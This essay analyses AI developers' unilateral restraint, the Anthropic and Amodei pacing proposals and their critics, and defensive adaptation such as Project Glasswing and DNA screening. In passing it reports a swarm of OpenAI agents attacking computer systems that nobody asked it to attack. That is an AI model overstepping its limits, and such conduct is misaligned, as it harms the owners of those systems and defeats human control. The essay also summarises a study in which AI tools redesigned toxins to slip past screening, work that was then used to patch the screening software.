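A company can slow down on its own without a treaty, inspectors, or promises from its rivals. In the two-player games, a developer that restrains itself alone scores nothing, but those games start both players level. A developer with a lead can slow down for a while without losing it.

### What a leader gains by slowing down

The most direct benefit of restraint is more time for safety work. While the leader holds back, nobody else has a more capable model, so the frontier advances more slowly. A follower that stops reduces the risk of an accident in its own laboratory but does not slow the frontier.

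The value of a pause depends on what researchers can do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. Slowing down to study their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models about what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

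Slowing down can also signal good faith. In the stag hunt, restraint is a developer's better choice only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will also hold back. If a pause raises the rival's confidence from 50 to 80 percent, restraint becomes the rival's better choice. The pause has to involve some sacrifice, because a developer that planned to race could also make a gesture that gave up nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a pause that involved a sacrifice would not change the rival's choice.

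When the leader slows down, followers who copy it also slow down because they have less to copy. They can train their models on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation, and they learn from what the leader publishes.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose an American leader is six months ahead of a Chinese rival that is advancing at the same speed. If the leader slows to 80 percent of the rival's speed, its lead shrinks by 0.2 months every month, so the rival catches up after 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months. In general, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − s) months, where s is the leader's speed as a fraction of its rival's.

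A leader that slows down and takes 30 months to make 24 months of progress ends up six months behind where it would have been at full speed, the same delay a six-month pause would cause. A gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period without adding to it.

Copying, theft and export controls do change the total:

| Leader's speed | What the rival does | How long the lead lasts | Total delay at the frontier |
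|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Advances at its usual speed | 6 months | 6 months |
| 80% | Advances at its usual speed | 30 months | 6 months |
| 80% | Gets half of its progress by copying the leader | 60 months | 12 months |
| 80% | Slows by 10% because export controls deny it chips | 60 months | 12 months |
| 80% | Speeds up by 10% because it obtains more chips | 20 months | 4 months |
| 80% | Steals half of the lead at the start | 15 months | 3 months |

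If half of a rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and the leader slows to 80 percent of its former speed, the rival's overall speed falls to 90 percent because its own work continues at full speed. But a rival that steals the weights of the leader's newest model can erase the whole lead overnight, whatever the leader planned to do with that lead.

These calculations assume that progress is steady and that the leader knows how far ahead it is. If AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead can amount to an increasingly large gap in capability, and a government may be less willing to give up that lead.

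Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If so, American companies could delay for six to 12 months before Chinese models caught up, but Amodei wants a year or two. The additional time would require slowing China down or reaching an agreement with it.

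A single company has even less lead time than its country does. If its nearest American rival is three months behind, stopping completely delays the frontier by three months at most. American companies can use the country's longer lead only if they all slow down, which requires them to coordinate.

### Biological weapons in 1969

Unilateral restraint is much easier when a party gives up something it hardly needs. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same. He limited American research to defensive work such as vaccines and ordered the military to destroy its existing stocks, which it had done by 1973.

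Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. It also had an interest in discouraging weapons that much poorer countries could afford. Its decision to give them up therefore did not depend on what the Soviet Union did.

Nixon treated chemical weapons differently in the same announcement. He promised not to use lethal ones first but kept the stocks so that the United States could answer a Soviet chemical attack in kind. The United States did not agree to destroy most of them until 1990, in a deal with the Soviet Union.

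The United States' 1969 decision to give up biological weapons helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union secretly continued its own programme. The United States could tolerate this because it had given up so little.

A general-purpose frontier model is more like chemical weapons, because a developer wants one more strongly if its rival has one. Some specific uses of AI are more like germ weapons. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, the most feasible international agreement. A developer could give up most of those uses on its own and lose few customers.

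### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known unilateral promise in AI. It said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the easing of the company's safety restrictions as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors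 are blazing ahead".

The company also gave more practical reasons. Anthropic (2026) found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly. The strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

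The new policy replaced the old promise with conditional ones:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety measures, and delay until it can.

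The first promise commits Anthropic to use up any lead it has. The second matches how a sensible player behaves in a stag hunt. Neither applies to a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation in which people most fear a disaster. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors when it revised the policy in July.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise had an escape clause. At first it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version also allowed this whenever a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

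They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it would not keep. But they think a real pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and that a report admitting to high risk won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

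The old policy had some of the influence its supporters hoped for. Within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and eleven companies eventually did. Anthropic also built stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at what it considered a reasonable cost. One company's example was enough to spread written policies and affordable safeguards, but we don't know whether others would have copied a pause, because Anthropic never had to make one under the policy.

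### The September proposal

Seven months later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had two reasons for writing it. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives independent outsiders much the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. They get offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
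2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, as far as they can verify them.

He set a limit on the second step, arguing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, those projects will pull ahead and threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes this passage and reports that rival chiefs endorsed the essay on 12 September: Elon Musk within about an hour, Sam Altman by early afternoon and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening.

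According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that the regulated companies shape for their own benefit.

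The chiefs had endorsed a direction without agreeing on a speed. Embedded evaluators, the step Anthropic took alone, spread fastest. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also said the company did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

A joint slowdown is harder than a slowdown by one company, because an agreement among competitors can break antitrust law. Amodei expects companies to need government support for some forms of coordination. The legal risk pushes companies towards acting separately, even though only a joint slowdown would let them use the whole American lead to slow down.

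*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September on what he calls "super intelligence", with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting and says the White House was considering making the framework binding.

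These commitments cover how companies supervise their work but don't limit how fast they work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord doesn't slow any company down, the companies didn't have to argue about who would fall behind.

### Anthropic's November measures

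On 30 November Amodei announced two steps that limit development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the industry must slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that no security incident prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI's September pause followed one.

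The other step is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment. He would like the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend that period. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long, which roughly indicates how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise if its rivals don't do the same.

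Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading companies are so close together that six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, less than two weeks after its record stock market debut, so investors did not seem alarmed. But other news may have moved the price, and one day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

How much do these measures delay dangerous AI? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

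| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The figures for the shorter wait assume it applies throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. If companies could exempt small updates, the delays would be shorter.

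The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect in the model, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delays one training run but continues its research, so it can use the six weeks to find better methods for that run. Customers may still wait six weeks longer for the product. The delay could therefore set Anthropic back more commercially than it delays dangerous capabilities, and its main value would lie in the safety work the company does in the meantime.

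### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US lead over China should be measured by computing power rather than by models. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Parrack considers this multiyear lead more important than being a few months ahead in research.

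A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. The extra chips let it run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks, so Parrack estimates that the laboratory works about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, it could slow to 53 percent of its top speed and still match its rival's pace, keeping its lead intact. To fall to 80 percent of its rival's speed, it would have to slow to 42 percent of its top speed.

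Computing power left over from research would run AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. Suppose China used half of its chips for research and the United States matched that amount. America would have 8.5 units left for every half unit left in China, or about 17 times as much. This calculation assumes only one American research programme. If four companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would be 14 to one, which is still a large advantage.

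Parrack also thinks that pacing might lose no time overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. Slowing down would also give American laboratories time to protect their secrets. The laboratories are not on course to withstand attacks by a determined state, and China could erase much of the American lead by distilling or stealing their models.

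Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail:

- **China pools its computing power and the United States does not.** If American chips were split equally among four companies and China put all of its own into one project, each American company would have 2.25 times as many chips as that project. If speed rises with computing power as Parrack's figures imply, the American advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.
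- **Export controls fail while America is slowing down.** If a leading American laboratory had only twice the computing power of its rival, it would be about 1.4 times as fast.
- **The United States loses its lead by accident.** A government that overestimates a lead of a few months could use it up before noticing the mistake.

Parrack still concludes that American laboratories can slow down safely. However, if they already did research almost twice as fast, their lead should have been growing quickly, but Amodei puts it at a year or less. Copying may be closing the gap, or the laboratories may be less than 1.9 times as fast. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, so the past may be a poor guide. But the case for slowing down safely depends heavily on export controls and on security good enough to stop theft, whatever speed the laboratories choose.

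### Too slow for some, too fast for others

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the AI race: reaching superintelligence first, or supplying the open-weight model, free for anyone to download and modify, that the rest of the world builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Leavy argues that two safeguards, testing models before release and ensuring their owners can withdraw them, would stifle American open-weight models. This is an objection to the safeguards, which would apply even if nobody slowed down.

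Amodei and his critics disagree less about speed than they seem to, because he too refuses to let China pull ahead. They disagree about how long the American lead is and whether racing would protect it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what a lead would consist of. To turn a better model into drones, a country also needs minerals, factories, energy and engineers, and one country could lead in models while the other leads in using them. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could frighten China into acting against Taiwan or American AI projects before it was too late. If so, an American lead large enough to allow a slowdown could also make conflict more likely.

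Others think the steps are far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's September plan was like slowing to 50. After the second essay he revised that to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI passes beyond control after six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. His figure is higher than Lifland's because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever the competition does.

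Lifland supports the waiting period but believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, more than any plausible American lead would allow. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Most of the plan's benefit comes from the agreement that the pause might bring about. If China read the pause as weakness, the United States would have given up part of its lead for a fairly short delay.

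In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions the theory behind Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract the best staff and rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that staying in the lead encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

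*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but opposes letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares, when its chief proposed slowing it. A leader can gain from limits that keep its rivals behind it, and it can drop a voluntary limit when keeping it becomes expensive. Embedded evaluators could tell the public that a company had broken its promise, but they could not make the company keep it. Amodei's second essay accepts part of this criticism by asking for legislation that would let the government block the release, and even the training, of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

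### Stopping alone

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the most complete form of unilateral restraint in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under SURA, someone who believes their frontier company is recklessly building a technology that could end the world should leave at once and explain the danger to governments and the press. Supporters such as Häggström apply the same advice to whole companies.

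Alexander wants to keep another option open, which he calls Plan C. Under this plan, the companies that care most about alignment race ahead and build as long a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

The lead budget helps explain the appeal of slowing down later. A leader gets the same total delay whenever it slows down, so it would do best to wait until the time is most useful. Researchers can learn more from a nearly superintelligent model than from today's models. A careful company that stopped now would also leave others to build the most advanced models. Anthropic gave this reason in February for dropping its promise.

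Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the crude nationalist case for winning the race. The reasoning in both is that AI is dangerous, that we are the good side, and that we must therefore get there first. He points out that Alexander himself had earlier favored "asymmetric weapons" such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, over violence and rhetoric, which work equally well for anyone. In Buterin's view, racing for a lead also works equally well for anyone, and every group that trusts its own motives can justify it. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, though he claims only medium confidence in his argument.

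His objection is partly practical. If two companies both follow Plan C, each has to stay ahead of the other, which creates the race that each hoped to win safely. Followers also copy and steal their advances, so the lead they are saving may be short. The companies also have to recognise the critical point before they pass it, but Anthropic could not tell whether its existing models had crossed much lower thresholds.

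Because American companies are only a few months apart, one that shut down its research entirely would delay the frontier by a few months at most, and a single employee who resigned would delay it by much less. The effect of stopping alone therefore depends almost entirely on the second half of the slogan, raising awareness. There is some evidence that this can work. The chiefs' calls for pacing in September came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity, though the summer's incidents had already alarmed many of the same people.

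## Why defence can be built piece by piece

A company that stops building frontier AI achieves little unless others follow, but much defensive work benefits whoever does it. Suppose a hospital faces a 10 percent chance of an attack that would cost it 100, so its expected loss is 10. If it spends 5 on a defence that removes the risk, it gains 5, whether or not other hospitals do the same. A defence is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. One that costs 2 and only halves the risk would gain the hospital 3.

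If AI raises the chance of an attack to 20 percent, the hospital gains 15 from the first defence, as long as that defence still works. Progress by attackers gives defenders more reason to act, whereas progress by a rival makes it riskier for an AI developer to slow down.

The calculation includes only the hospital's own losses. If 60 of the 100 fell on patients who could not recover the money, the hospital would be spending 5 to save 4, and it might decide against it.

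Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies similar reasoning to companies and countries. A country that gets advanced AI first also suffers its accidents and misuse first, and a runner-up that handles them slightly better can overtake it. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and does the leader 90 worth of harm. A rival that starts two years later and suffers 5 percent less harm gains 14.5 a year to the leader's 10, and its total passes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader began. If the leader suffered only 20 worth of harm a year, catching up would take 162 years. Competition therefore gives countries a strong reason to build resilience only if AI turns out to be very disruptive.

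### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events by which AI causes damage: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to others, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restraint acts at the start of the chain, while adaptation acts on the last three links through measures Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy.

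One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. For a power grid, the measures might look like this:

| Stage | Possible measures | Who can take them |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the attack harder or riskier to attempt | Track and prosecute attackers across borders | Governments acting together |
| Defence: stop the attempt from succeeding | Use AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software | The grid operator |
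| Remedy: limit the damage if it succeeds | Keep backup generators and rehearse restarting the grid | Each hospital and each operator |

If each stage halves the damage that would otherwise get through, all three together reduce it to an eighth. If the governments never reach their agreement, the other two stages still reduce it to a quarter. This calculation assumes that the stages fail independently. A backup generator, for example, is much less useful if its controls are on the network the attackers have broken into.

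Bernardi and colleagues describe choosing the measures as a repeating cycle of three steps. The grid operator first works out which attacks AI is about to make easier. It then compares possible responses, including their costs and any useful activity they would obstruct. It carries out the best ones, checks whether they work, and starts again. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

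Road safety is an encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, while speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving also helped. But cars had been common for decades by then, and speed limits are rules that governments impose on everyone. The example is therefore stronger evidence that adaptation can work than that it can work quickly or without coordination.

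### What lowers the need for coordination

The hospital can act alone mainly because the benefit is local. Its backups and staff training protect its own patients. However, much of its software comes from other people, and it can't repair that code itself. The argument from local benefit therefore applies better to how an organisation runs its systems than to the software they are built from.

Partial effort also tends to give partial protection, as in the power grid example. Inside a single network it may not, because an intruder needs only one unprotected entry point. This is a weakest-link problem, but the same manager is responsible for every entry point and doesn't need a treaty to secure them all.

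Defensive measures usually don't require inspections, because they work without anyone knowing what others are doing. For example, Jackson suggests that a company could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, that infrastructure operators could keep manual controls, and that people could keep some money in an account their AI agent can't reach. Tools that would also help attackers are an exception, because whoever distributes them has to check who is asking. Checking a security engineer's credentials is still much easier than inspecting a rival country's laboratories.

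A defence remains useful even if a rival refuses to cooperate. If China rejected limits on AI, an American limit would lose much of its value, but an American hospital's backups would work as well as before. However, a country that keeps developing more capable models may also produce better tools for attack, so a defence that was adequate last year may need replacing.

Finally, one party's invention can serve everyone. A new vaccine or a repair to widely used software is a best-shot good, meaning that one capable contributor is enough to provide it. The parties don't need an agreement, though each may still wait for another to act. The invention is most likely to appear when one party gains enough from it to pay the whole cost.

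### The adaptation buffer

Defenders need time even when they can act without anyone's permission. Toner calls the time they have an "adaptation buffer", the period between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available.

The interval ends because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, even while the cost of training the best model of the day rises. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight.

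Toner distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed capability. Governments can track the few computing clusters that can train the best models. But if they want to stop anyone from obtaining a model that helps novices hack a power grid, they have to watch smaller and smaller computers every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

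Her alternative is to prepare before the capability spreads. Governments could warn infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face and help them change their practices. Software companies could build the newest models into defensive products before attackers have anything similar. Officials could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by forecasting a dangerous capability early, so that it starts sooner, or by delaying the release of open models, so that it ends later. One way to forecast a capability is to run trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner warns that the buffer can also end suddenly if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

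The current buffer seems to last months rather than years. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, this gives a rough idea of how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models more directly and put the average lag at about three months. Both figures describe general ability, and the lag in a particular skill such as hacking may differ.

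Seven months is not a long time to fix software. By convention, people who discover a flaw give its maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. If the maintainers take all 90, users have about four months left to install the fix.

### Favouring defensive technology

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls for people to speed up technologies that favour defenders. He objects to racing for a lead because that strategy works equally well for anyone. His programme, which he calls "d/acc" for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration, covers protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and false information. He prefers defences that people can use without handing power to a central authority, since a government strong enough to protect everyone may itself become a threat.

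Many of his examples suit a piecemeal approach. A school that filters its air protects its own pupils, whether or not other schools do the same. Its pupils also catch fewer ordinary colds, so the filters can be worth buying even if nobody ever releases an engineered virus. A restraint regime, by contrast, depends on its members believing in the danger.

The programme still requires someone to judge which technologies favour defence. An air filter clearly does, but an AI model that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so who gets it first may matter more than what it is. Buterin doesn't claim that defence will always be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

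### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start with a model of this ambiguous kind, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a later expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare.

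Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for Anthropic's claim of a leap in cyber ability. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). On about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

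The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. Earlier models were also already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages for defenders were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws to fix first.

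These estimates suggest how long the head start might last. If open models trail the trend by seven months and Mythos was seven months ahead of it, open models would match Mythos's hacking ability after about 14 months, in June 2027. With a three-month lag, they would do so in February 2027. Faster progress would bring both dates forward. Part of the ability has already spread, since the startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos.

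What have defenders done with the time? Most of the published numbers measure effort or output, and very few measure harm.

| What the number measures | Figure | What it says about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, plus a $35 million credit fund announced in August | How much defenders could attempt |
| Possible flaws in open-source software | 37,966 by 2 November | What Claude suspected before anyone checked |
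| Serious flaws that reviewers checked by May | 1,587 of 1,752 were real | Most of the reviewed warnings were genuine |
| Open-source repairs in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 by 2 November | Users who install these repairs are safer |
| Harm prevented | One fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at a partner bank | A direct benefit, but a single case |

The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed drew the most criticism. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

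Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6 percent, which is too low because Anthropic (2026) includes every suspected flaw in the larger number, even those nobody has reviewed or reported. As of May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 percent, with most of the usual 90 days remaining. The count of repairs is also uncertain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes when its ledger showed 202. He also found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

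The ledger leaves out what companies repair in their own products, where progress was much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), business customers using a generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these businesses were mostly repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Consistent with the hospital example, defenders moved faster where they owned the software and kept the benefit than where a few volunteers did the work for everybody.

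None of this shows how much harm Glasswing has prevented. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The repairs may have come in time, or attackers may never have been interested in those flaws. Once attackers have models as capable as Mythos, a better test would be to compare successful attacks on organisations that had early access with those on similar organisations that did not.

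### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Searching for flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Formal verification can rule out a particular kind of flaw by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, but this has usually taken specialists years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and the verification firm Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, or collections of reusable code. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs.

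A proof can cover far more inputs than testing can, even when each input is tiny. An input of eight bytes, the length of a short password, can take about 18 billion billion values. A computer that tried a million of them every second would need more than 580,000 years to finish, whereas a proof covers them all. A proof also stays valid however capable attackers become, so this kind of defence doesn't have to be replaced with every new generation of AI.

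Its guarantee is narrow, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. They show that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, a design that few laptops or servers use. A program can also satisfy every proof and still make other kinds of error, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong person.

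Claude found bugs along the way that had gone undetected for years, and fixing them helps sooner than the proofs do. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies three obstacles to wider use: missing tools, high costs, and organisations that don't adopt verified code once it exists. AI has clearly reduced the cost, but it does much less to increase adoption, which matters because a proof doesn't protect people who are still running the old version.

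### Screening orders for dangerous DNA

Defences against biological attack can also get ahead of a new capability. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to compare customers' orders with known toxins and viruses. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used freely available AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but their predicted structures stayed similar. Screening software missed many of the new versions.

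The team told the software's makers before publishing and helped them develop patches. The patched software caught, on average, about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. A few researchers and companies had made good use of a small adaptation buffer without needing any limit on the AI tools themselves.

The 97 percent detection rate comes from tests on a computer. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they don't know how many would have been harmful, and nobody knows whether the patches have stopped an attack. The patches also help only where companies screen their orders.

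## Where defence needs coordination after all

The hospital that spends 5 to avoid an expected loss of 10 gains regardless of what other hospitals do, but only if attackers cannot get in through another organisation. But hospitals share patient records, laboratories and billing companies, and an intruder who breaks into one organisation can often get into the next. How much a hospital gains from its defences then depends partly on how well its partners defend themselves.

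### When attackers come in through a partner

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using airline luggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but in 2002 almost no airline screened bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

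Suppose the hospital shares a network with one partner. Direct attacks still have a 10 percent chance of costing the hospital 100. If the partner has no defence, attackers also have a 30 percent chance of getting in through the partner and causing the same loss. The hospital's own defence blocks only direct attacks.

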